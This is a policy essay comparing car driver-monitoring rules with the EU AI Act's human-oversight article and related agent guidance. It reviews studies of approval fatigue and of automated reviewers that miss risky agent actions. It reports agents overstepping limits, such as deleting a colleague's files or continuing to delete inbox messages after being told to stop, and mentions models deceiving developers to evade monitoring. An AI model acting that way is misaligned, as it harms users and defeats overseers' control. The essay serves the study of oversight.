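Frequent revision seems to follow Collingridge's advice to favour decisions that are easy to correct. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025), the Spanish version of Regulation 171 issued with the first amendments, says that the regulation is based on data from a limited number of cars and is subject to continuous review as makers report more.

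The schedule left the reports little chance to influence the amendments. The drafters proposed the 01 series less than three months after the original regulation took effect, and manufacturers have to submit their general safety data only once a year. According to a list of United Nations documents, Britain, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden asked for experience from existing systems in January 2025, when the proposal already existed. The working party approved the 02 series less than four months after the 01 series came into force. Whatever evidence supported these changes, very little of it can have come from cars approved under the previous version.

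The amendments allow makers to offer hands-free driving but don't require it, so the risk is that countries removed a safeguard too early. Only three of the regulation's safeguards apply directly to the driver at the moment of a lane change: the hand on the wheel, the confirmation and the eye check. Evidence that hands on the wheel are a poor proxy for attention justifies testing a replacement, but it doesn't show that the replacement works.

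Revisions also loosen the rules faster than they tighten them. A maker that wants a new permission can seek approval under the new version as soon as it takes effect, but stricter monitoring in the same version reaches other makers only when countries stop accepting older approvals. A late change to the 02 series, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, set 1 September 2029 as a date for refusing type approvals, presumably those under earlier versions. If the reports show that 5 seconds is too long, a shorter limit could take about as long to reach every new model.

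Waiting let China avoid some of this. Its officials could examine cars already on sale, study a foreign regulation and its critics, and write one standard for the whole market. The mandate still seems delayed on all three checks. Harm was on record abroad from 2016, Euro NCAP had a usable test for driver monitoring by 2023, and well over half of new Chinese cars had the technology before the standard took effect. Regulation 171 was available as a model from 2024, so the clearest part of the delay is a little over two years. That is short for vehicle regulation, but at more than ten million cars a year, a very large number of systems reached the road without a compulsory standard.

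A modest early rule on warnings and crash reports would have placed little burden on China and given it evidence for the later standard. The simplest improvement for the UN would be to wait for more evidence before it removes another check on the driver. The drafting group now has an opportunity to do this, because in 2026 it asked for feedback from people who had put Regulation 171 into practice and suspended its work until it received concrete proposals.

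## The first rules on human oversight of software agents, 2021 to 2026

UN Regulation 171 sets a time limit, in seconds, for a car to warn an inattentive driver. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of some AI systems but contains no comparable figure. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before software agents were in common use, and the EU published the final text in July 2024. The EU has since postponed the oversight duties to the end of 2027 or later. Singapore, China and the United States have produced documents specifically about agents, but none is binding law.

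### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 of the Act applies only to systems classed as high-risk. Its duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The people who oversee the system usually work for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. For example, a large employer might use an agent to screen job applications, with a recruiter overseeing it. The agent reads each CV, ranks the applicants, rejects the weakest and invites the rest to interview.

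The official text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the agent and its interface so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A recruiter who accepts every ranking without reading it is arguably misusing the agent in this way.

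The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it could make the agent hold every rejection until the recruiter releases it, or tell the employer to check a sample each week.

The provider must also enable the overseer to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

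| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the screening agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's relevant abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that it misreads some foreign qualifications, and noticing a sudden rise in rejections |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Training that shows confident rankings that were wrong |
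| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether a score of 80 is a rank or a probability |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Reinstating a rejected applicant |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Halting a batch of rejection letters, with a record of which ones have gone out |

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the article's only numerical requirement, and it works much like an approval prompt that two people must accept. But EU or national law can waive it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are probably among the main uses of the technology.

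### No figures for time or workload

Article 14 names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but on this point it requires only that the provider enable the overseer to remain aware of the tendency. Knowing about a bias doesn't make a person immune to it, and the provider has little control over the conditions that produce it. If the employer gives the recruiter 600 decisions to review in an eight-hour day, each gets 48 seconds, and a notice about automation bias won't make up for that. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it sets no maximum workload either.

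Article 14 also has no equivalent of the time budget or the minimal risk manoeuvre. The overseer must have a way to stop the agent, but the agent doesn't have to stop if the overseer fails to respond, so the screening agent could keep rejecting applicants while the recruiter is away. By contrast, a Level 2 car approved under Regulation 171 must begin to stop when its driver ignores the warnings.

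Some of this vagueness is justified, because Article 14 covers exam marking, credit decisions and the control of power networks, and no single number of seconds would make sense for all of them. The EU normally puts general requirements in the law and leaves the details to technical standards. Article 14 is therefore a performance rule without a measurement, and its practical meaning depends heavily on a standard that isn't final yet.

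### Which agents fall under it

The Act has no category for agents. An agent is high-risk if its intended purpose falls in a listed area. The law firm Cooley gives employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure as examples. An agent can also be high-risk as a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment. The screening agent is therefore covered. The agent that pays a company's invoices and an agent that writes and runs code normally aren't, even though either could do expensive damage.

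Some agents are harder to classify. An agent that performs only a narrow procedural task in a listed area, such as sorting applications by date, may be exempt from the high-risk duties, though its provider must still register it. A general-purpose agent may not be high-risk when it is sold, but an employer that then uses it to screen job applicants may take on the provider's duties, including responsibility for the design of an interface it did not create.

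Article 14 also does not apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves them to vehicle law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, says that such sectoral laws will eventually include requirements corresponding to those for high-risk AI. The EU's driver-monitoring rules may then have to reflect Article 14, even though they are already far more specific.

For agents outside the high-risk class, the Act's requirement on AI literacy, meaning staff's ability to use AI knowledgeably, comes closest to a duty about the overseer. Companies originally had to take measures to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have only had to support its development, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A firm that lets its staff approve an agent's commands doesn't have to show that they understand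 those commands.

### Why the EU moved the dates

Most duties for high-risk AI were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The 2026 regulation moved these dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The main stated reasons were that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were ready on time. These delays had made compliance more expensive than the EU expected.

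A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has recognised in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without such a standard, the provider of the screening agent would have to show by its own methods that recruiters could oversee the agent "effectively", and would not know whether an authority would agree.

According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. The two bodies missed the first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August. That October, they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

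The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the proposal would have applied the high-risk rules only once standards and other support tools were in place. The final law sets fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around them, but the standards could again not be ready in time.

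The EU had also set the dates for its driver-distraction rule before it had a test, but it kept to them. The Commission's job was easier there because it could define distraction by where a driver looks and for how long, while nobody has an equally simple measure of whether a recruiter has thought about a rejection.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were more cosmetic than real and only gave the EU more time. Raposo objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, which later deadlines do not fix. Someone who thinks Article 14 requires too little could make the same criticism, since the amendments did not change its wording.

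The postponement also means that a provider that lawfully puts a model of the screening agent on the market before December 2027 can generally keep selling it without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This exemption makes sense for a machine whose design stays the same for years, but providers update agents constantly. Whether an agent stays exempt will often depend on whether replacing the underlying AI model, for example, counts as a significant change.

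### The European standard on oversight

The first draft of the European standard covered human oversight together with logging and transparency, and comments on it closed in November 2024, according to the Serbian standards institute, ISS. By March 2026, ISS listed a separate project that included oversight (ISS, 2026). Germany's standards institute, DIN, published the resulting draft, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The draft is aimed mainly at providers and isn't specific to any sector.

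The contents list published by DIN includes clauses on several matters that Article 14 omits, including the time a person has to react, overload, and what to do when a person can't technically intervene in real time. It also includes a clause on testing for automation bias, although that clause takes up less than a page of the roughly thirty-page draft.

The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. The alert resembles a takeover request. The draft has no separate category for approval before each action, though this is a common way to supervise an agent. The closest provision is a clause on biometric identification, which calls for technical means to prevent the system from releasing matches that nobody has reviewed.

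By October 2026, the only harmonised standard for the Act was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite. EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, so a provider could follow it closely and still make a poor approval screen. Until the oversight standard is final, companies can turn to national guidance, such as the *Human oversight guideline* from Spain's AI agency, AESIA, or to the international guidance ISO/IEC 42105, a draft of which was open for comment until February 2026 (DIN's *Information technology* (2025)). Neither gives the legal presumption that comes with a harmonised standard.

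### Singapore, China and NIST on agents

Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises companies to identify significant checkpoints at which an agent must get a person's approval, especially before high-stakes or hard-to-undo actions such as deleting data or making a payment. The invoice agent could match bills to orders without asking and stop for approval only before it sent money. Fewer prompts should mean less approval fatigue, if the company chooses the checkpoints well. But checkpoints can miss harm that builds up over several steps that each look harmless. If the agent has already accepted a forged change of bank details, the payment it presents for approval may look normal.

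The framework also recommends regular audits of whether human oversight works. This goes further than Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively but doesn't require anyone to check whether they do. However, the framework is voluntary and sets no pass mark, so each company can decide what counts as working.

China's May 2026 policy on agents sets out tiers of decision authority. These establish in advance which decisions belong to a person and which an agent may make, rather than letting the agent decide whatever it technically can. A company using such tiers might let the invoice agent pay routine bills, require approval for a new payee, and let only a person raise the spending limit. Tiers enforced by software protect people even when they aren't paying attention. The policy isn't binding, unlike China's compulsory standard for Level 2 cars, but the government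 could make the tiers binding later through laws or similar standards.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards, began an AI Agent Standards Initiative. It focuses on security, the ability of different agents to work together, and identity, meaning how a computer system can tell which agent is acting and for whom. Identity matters for oversight because a log is of little use if it doesn't show whether a person or an agent made a payment. Crash investigators had the same problem when a car didn't record whether its automation was on. But the initiative doesn't require any company to supervise its agents, and NIST can't enforce the resulting standards.

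### Incident reports in California and New York

Some American states have passed laws on reporting AI incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report.

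These duties cover only very serious events. In California, critical incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. If a tired employee approved a command that wiped a company's customer records, nobody would normally have to report it. The duty to report falls on the model's developer, which may never learn how a customer's staff supervised an agent.

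NHTSA's crash-reporting order set a much lower threshold than the state laws, which let the agency find patterns across hundreds of crashes. Reports under the state laws can reveal a rare disaster, but they won't show how often ordinary oversight fails. Neither the order nor the state laws require companies to report how much people use the systems, so nobody can calculate a rate.

### Green's objection to the whole approach

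Ben Green, an American scholar of algorithms in government, challenged the assumption behind these rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). The 41 policies he examined relied on people to catch and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the available evidence suggested that people can't do this reliably because they accept bad advice and override good advice.

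Green argues that such policies can do harm as well as fail to help. Officials can justify adopting an otherwise unacceptable algorithm by promising that a person will check every decision. If the algorithm then makes a mistake, the person who was supposed to catch it takes the blame instead of the agency and its supplier. The Level 2 loophole that Koopman describes shifts responsibility in much the same way.

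Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency, before it used an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the agency's case. Article 14, by contrast, requires human oversight from the start and leaves evidence that it works for later.

Imperfect oversight is better than none if the reviewer is an extra safeguard on a system that would be acceptable anyway. In that case, a reviewer who catches three in ten fraudulent payments saves the company money. But if the company gives the agent access to larger accounts because a reviewer is there, the seven payments that get through may cost more than the three that the reviewer stops. The value of imperfect oversight therefore depends partly on how organisations behave once they have an overseer. Green's evidence came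 mainly from people who received a prediction or recommendation and then made the decision, so it can't settle how well people supervise agents that act for themselves.

### Checklists and experiments

Green's demand for evidence raises the question of how to test oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes methods ranging from checklists to experiments.

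With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. These checks are cheap and repeatable, but each is a proxy for effective oversight. The recruiter could pass them all and still approve 600 rankings a day without reading them. It is also hard to know where the list should end, since it could cover the overseer's skills, the length of shifts and much else.

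In an experiment, people oversee the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, step in when necessary and correct the decisions properly. NHTSA's distraction test and the EU's drowsiness test already use volunteers in a similar way. Researchers can also compare designs, for instance to find which kind of explanation helps overseers most.

Testing quickly becomes expensive. In an example for the screening agent, ten recruiters each review 200 decisions, including 10 that the testers deliberately made wrong. If the recruiters catch 70 of the 100 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 79 percent, or in a wider range if some recruiters are much better than others. The test must also count the good decisions that recruiters overturn, because a recruiter who rejected every decision would catch every error.

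The error rate of one in twenty is a harder problem, because it is probably far higher than the recruiters would meet at work, and people tend to miss events more often when they are rare. If the agent's real error rate were one in a thousand, the recruiters would have to review 100,000 decisions to meet 100 errors. At 48 seconds per decision, that would take more than 1,300 hours. Testers can save time by planting errors more densely, but the result may then overstate how well the overseers catch errors.

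Langer and colleagues raise further difficulties. Results from hiring may not carry over to credit or medicine, and it is unclear whether a company should repeat the test whenever the system or the staff change. Sometimes there is no agreed right answer to score against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so two experts could disagree about whether the recruiter should have stepped in. Small firms may also lack people who can run such studies.

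They suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. That would save money, but a checklist is likely to give its clearest result when a company has good paperwork, which is weak evidence that its overseers are paying attention. It might be better to choose the method by risk and require experiments for widely sold systems whose mistakes are serious or hard to reverse. A provider could then spread the cost of one study over many customers, and deployers could plant a few errors in everyday work to check whether the results hold for their own staff.

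Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete, testable standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and a company could justify whatever it had done as the best option available. Even a modest pass mark would prevent that. To set one sensibly, a regulator needs to know how well people supervise agents now, and researchers have only recently begun to measure this.

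## How people supervise agents, and how it differs from supervising a car

Most measurements of how people supervise software agents come from programming, the first field to adopt agents on a large scale. The largest datasets cover Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, it prompted most users by default for approval before taking such actions, so its developer, Anthropic, could count how often they approved.

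### Prompts and plans

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of approval prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. High approval rates can't prove the approval fatigue that Anthropic sees in these figures. If 20 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.8 percent of them.

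Users treated plans very differently, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude Code presented for approval. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, whereas most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies the single-line command as the least informative kind of prompt. A rejected plan doesn't show that the user spotted a danger, since they may just have wanted a different approach. *Waypoint* (2026) cites another coding system whose engineers approved 82 percent of plans, and research in which reading a plausible plan increased misplaced trust.

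Many users had also found ways to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent.

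Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic thinks these users had moved from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical context. The figures are therefore evidence that people steer their agents, but little evidence of whether they would catch a dangerous command.

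### The study of 1,053 testers

To measure that directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each coding session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, a separate AI model that checks an agent's proposed actions against the user's requests and blocks actions that look dangerous or unauthorized.

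| | Reviewer blocked the command | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the automated reviewer caught 89 percent. Of the 116 that the reviewer missed, the testers caught only six, so a person added very little as a second check under these conditions. The testers' rejection rate also fell during long sessions, from about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

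These numbers may not reflect the general rate of human failure. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published the results when it made the automated reviewer the default. The testers worked in a test environment, where none of their own code was at risk. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent comes from comparing different people. Those who had got through 50 prompts may have been quicker or less careful from the start.

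The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably helped the reviewer. In an earlier Anthropic test, the reviewer missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

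Independent researchers found much higher rates on ambiguous tasks. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automated reviewers of three products, including Claude Code. The reviewers approved 54 to 93 percent of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files without saying whose, and the agent proposed deleting a colleague's. Nearly all the errors involved unstated limits like this one. When the researchers added the limits to the requests, the reviewers approved only 8 to 26 percent of these actions.

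The user who gave the instruction has an advantage here over an automated reviewer, because they know what they meant. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and acknowledges that for someone who checks every action carefully, its automated reviewer may be worse than their own checking.

### Independent studies of people

Other experiments found that people catch more than Anthropic's testers did, though they still miss a great deal. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction that the user had set. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file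 name looks ordinary, so the prompt gives no hint of the problem. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
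| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The further gain from arranging it better was statistically uncertain. Even with the best prompt, which took twice as long as the simplest one, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the assistant's task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who were asked about every action blocked about 60 percent of the seven. A second group saw only ten prompts, because an automated reviewer had let the other actions through, and blocked 54 percent. A third group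 set rules in advance for four kinds of action. They chose "ask me" for 81 percent of the rules, but then approved most of what the assistant asked for and blocked only 40 percent of the seven. Some of these approvals were probably deliberate, since a person may want travel insurance they didn't request.

The volunteers in both experiments had little to do except judge requests, and they often saw suspicious ones, while Anthropic's testers were busy coding and saw one. The difference fits older research on automation complacency, in which people monitored a machine well until other work competed for their attention.

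Records of real work are consistent with the experiments. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, and the number of comments they left fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over that period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra trust, and the study did not directly measure code quality.

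*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64 percent of whom said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who read an agent's code carefully, the figure was 61 percent. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't, at 70 percent compared with 43 percent. Heavy use could explain this gap, since heavy users hear of more incidents and see more prompts, but the paper still found a gap after adjusting for how much people used agents. The data are self-reported and the sample doesn't represent all developers, but the results give little support to the idea, found in the EU's AI Act, that awareness of a risk makes an overseer more careful.

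Approval fatigue also shows up in accident reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. In one case, the agent asked to run a script called setup.py, a request that looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

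According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the competing agent developers Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on research with software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect tiredness rather than preference, so a product that learns from a user's past clicks could treat approvals given out of fatigue as standing permission.

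### An illustration with 10,000 actions

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 20 of which are dangerous. The table below is only illustrative, because it combines rates from different studies and nobody knows how common dangerous actions are.

| Method | Assumed share of dangerous actions caught | Prompts or blocks | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 5–17% | 10,000 prompts | 1–3 |
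| A person approves only irreversible actions | 45–76% | 80 prompts | 9–15 |
| An automated reviewer checks every action | 83–89% | 57–58 blocks, about 40 of them mistaken | 17–18 |

The first row uses the rates from Anthropic's testers. Almost all the prompts come after the fiftieth, so one catch is more likely than three. A person would spend about 45 hours on the prompts at 16 seconds each, the median for the simplest prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Anthropic reports that confining Claude Code to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, reduced its prompts by 84 percent. The same reduction here would leave 1,600 prompts.

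The second row assumes that 0.8 percent of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated from its customers' traffic, and that these include all 20 dangerous actions. One prompt in four would then be dangerous, so the table uses catch rates from volunteers who also saw unsafe requests often. Reviewing the prompts would take well under an hour. But software would have to identify the 80 irreversible actions, and nobody would see a dangerous action that it had classed as reversible.

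The number of mistaken blocks in the third row is based on the 0.4 percent rate that Anthropic measured on its own employees' work. The person would be interrupted fewer than 57 times, because the agent usually finds another way to proceed after a block. The results would be much worse if users left their limits unstated. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the best of the three reviewers caught 46 percent of out-of-scope actions, or nine here, and wrongly blocked far more than 0.4 percent of legitimate ones.

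### Time to decide, and the chance to undo

The supervisor of an agent has a very large advantage over a driver because the agent can usually wait. A Level 3 car gives the driver about ten seconds to take over before it starts to stop, and some people need longer than that to understand the traffic. An approval prompt can stay on the screen overnight, and the only harm is delay. The agent can also ask for help before it makes a mistake, which resembles a takeover request with no time limit. According to Anthropic, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

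Pausing does not have to slow the work down either. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that tasks took 13.5 percent less time when people confirmed an agent's work at intermediate points instead of only at the end.

The advantage disappears when an agent doesn't stop to ask. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and continued when she told it to stop. A typed instruction may not override an agent the way a brake pedal overrides a car's automation. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) points out that an agent can also work faster than a person can read and in several systems at once, so a small mistake spreads. Supervising a running agent can therefore be harder than supervising a car.

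Supervising an agent is also easier because some of its actions can be undone. A programmer can restore an earlier version of a file, whereas nobody can undo a collision. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of actions are irreversible, which is encouraging, although an AI model made the classification and looked at actions one at a time. Being able to undo an action also helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. If an agent replaces a supplier's bank details with a fraudster's, a clerk can change them back, but that won't recover money the company has already paid.

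### Several agents at once

A driver supervises one car, but the user of an agent often starts a second while the first is working, which makes oversight harder. If a person supervises five agents and each needs approval every two minutes, a prompt arrives every 24 seconds on average. The volunteers who had a full history to read took 33 to 39 seconds for a typical decision, so this person would have to fall behind or read less.

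In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 58 percent of developers found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people ran three web tasks at the same time. Most wanted to leave an agent working and come back later, but the record of its actions was so long and repetitive that they struggled to catch up. Coming back to an agent after an hour is a little like a Level 3 takeover, though the person has more time than the driver and has to work out what happened instead of looking at the road.

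### Attention that a camera can't measure

Car regulators moved from checking drivers' hands to checking their eyes because a driver who looks at the road has a fair chance of seeing a hazard. Checking the eyes of someone overseeing an AI agent reveals much less, because a person can stare at a command for a minute without understanding it. This makes it harder to check whether the overseer is doing the job.

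*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who wore eye-tracking glasses while they worked with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of these 71 defects. In 79 percent of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their eye movements didn't reliably predict whether they would find the defect.

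Time was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. But time is also a proxy, and a poor one to enforce, because a person can leave a prompt open without reading it.

A visible failure briefly made people more alert. Participants resolved half of the hidden defects that came directly after a task in which the checks had failed, but only one of 11 when a trouble-free task came in between. These groups were very small, but if the result holds, an occasional planted error would keep overseers alert only briefly.

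### Overseers without licences, products without fixed designs

A driving licence shows that the holder could at some point drive a car unaided, though the test for it doesn't cover supervising automation. Nobody needs a licence to approve an agent's commands, which makes oversight harder because more skilled programmers catch more mistakes. In the same study, beginners resolved 17 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent. Experience with agents made no measurable difference, so a person who has used them every day for a year may be no better at catching their mistakes than a newcomer with the same programming skill.

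People who supervise agents may also lose the skill to do it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues, without measuring the effect, that people stay competent to oversee a task by practising it, and that AI systems now do the work that gave them that practice. Its example is a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years and gradually gets worse at noticing what a draft has left out. Drivers face the same risk, but most still drive by hand for part of each trip.

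Agents also change much faster than cars. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists corrections from late August and mid-November. In August, sessions on three subscription plans started with the automated reviewer. By November, interactive sessions on every plan did, and the version number had gone from 2.1.246 to 2.1.322 in 11 weeks. A user who learned in July that the program would ask before acting could be wrong by autumn. Test results go out of date just as quickly. When Anthropic compared its reviewer with a competitor's, it noted that the competitor had released a new version the week before.

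Rapid change makes oversight harder on balance, because neither people's habits nor the evidence can keep up. But it also lets a developer give every user a better prompt within days.

### When the agent describes its own work

A driver can see the road through the windscreen even if the car's display is wrong. The overseer of an agent often knows only what the agent or its software reports, which makes oversight considerably harder. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant used an agent to order a pizza with two side dishes. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the basket. The participant believed this, but the basket held only two.

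This can happen without deception. An agent that has misunderstood a task will tend to describe it in the same mistaken terms, and its account may sound reasonable. When participants in that research accepted a wrong answer, they often said it was because the agent's process looked sensible. The researchers then designed a clearer display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. A further 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before.

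To guard against a similar problem, Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from its automated reviewer, so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. Human overseers usually get no such protection, and they may read the agent's explanation first. The best prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues avoided this by drawing on a separate record of what the agent had done. Agents could have this advantage over cars, because software can log every action exactly, while no sensor captures everything that happens on a road.

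### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little real control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

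In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin applies the idea to a fatal 2018 crash in Arizona. A self-driving Uber test car failed to classify a pedestrian correctly and killed her while the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The case fits the idea only in part, because the driver could have watched the road. But Uber had assigned the driver to monitor the car passively, a task people were known to do badly.

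Htin describes a sharper version of this problem among social workers who use predictive software. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override a prediction and a tragedy follows, but also blame them if they follow a prediction that turns out to be biased.

The supervisor of an agent can easily end up in the same position. Suppose an employee approves the file of raw invoice rows. More than half of the volunteers who saw the simplest prompt approved unsafe requests. The log will record the employee's name, the time and a click on "approve", but it may not record that this was the day's three-hundredth prompt, or that the prompt gave no clue to what was in the file. Blaming the employee would be fairer if they had switched off the checks against company rules or ignored a clear statement of the consequence.

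To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs to know what the overseer saw and how much time they had. Only 20 percent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they kept even a basic record by logging or auditing their agents' actions.

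## When and how to require oversight features for agents

Few users keep records of what their agents do, so regulators have about as little evidence on agents as NHTSA had on Level 2 cars before its reporting order. Several authors have already drawn analogies between cars and agents, but they mostly discuss who should be liable or whether to regulate at all. They say less about which features to require and when.

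### Arguments from cars to agents

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a brief from the European think tank Interface, takes Britain's automated-vehicle law as its model. It proposes five levels of agent autonomy, with responsibility moving from the user to the developer as the user loses control. It also suggests compulsory logs, and insurance that pays victims promptly and then recovers the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. A prompt could hand responsibility back to the user, but only if the user can intervene. Without that condition, a developer could shed responsibility by showing a prompt that few people would read properly.

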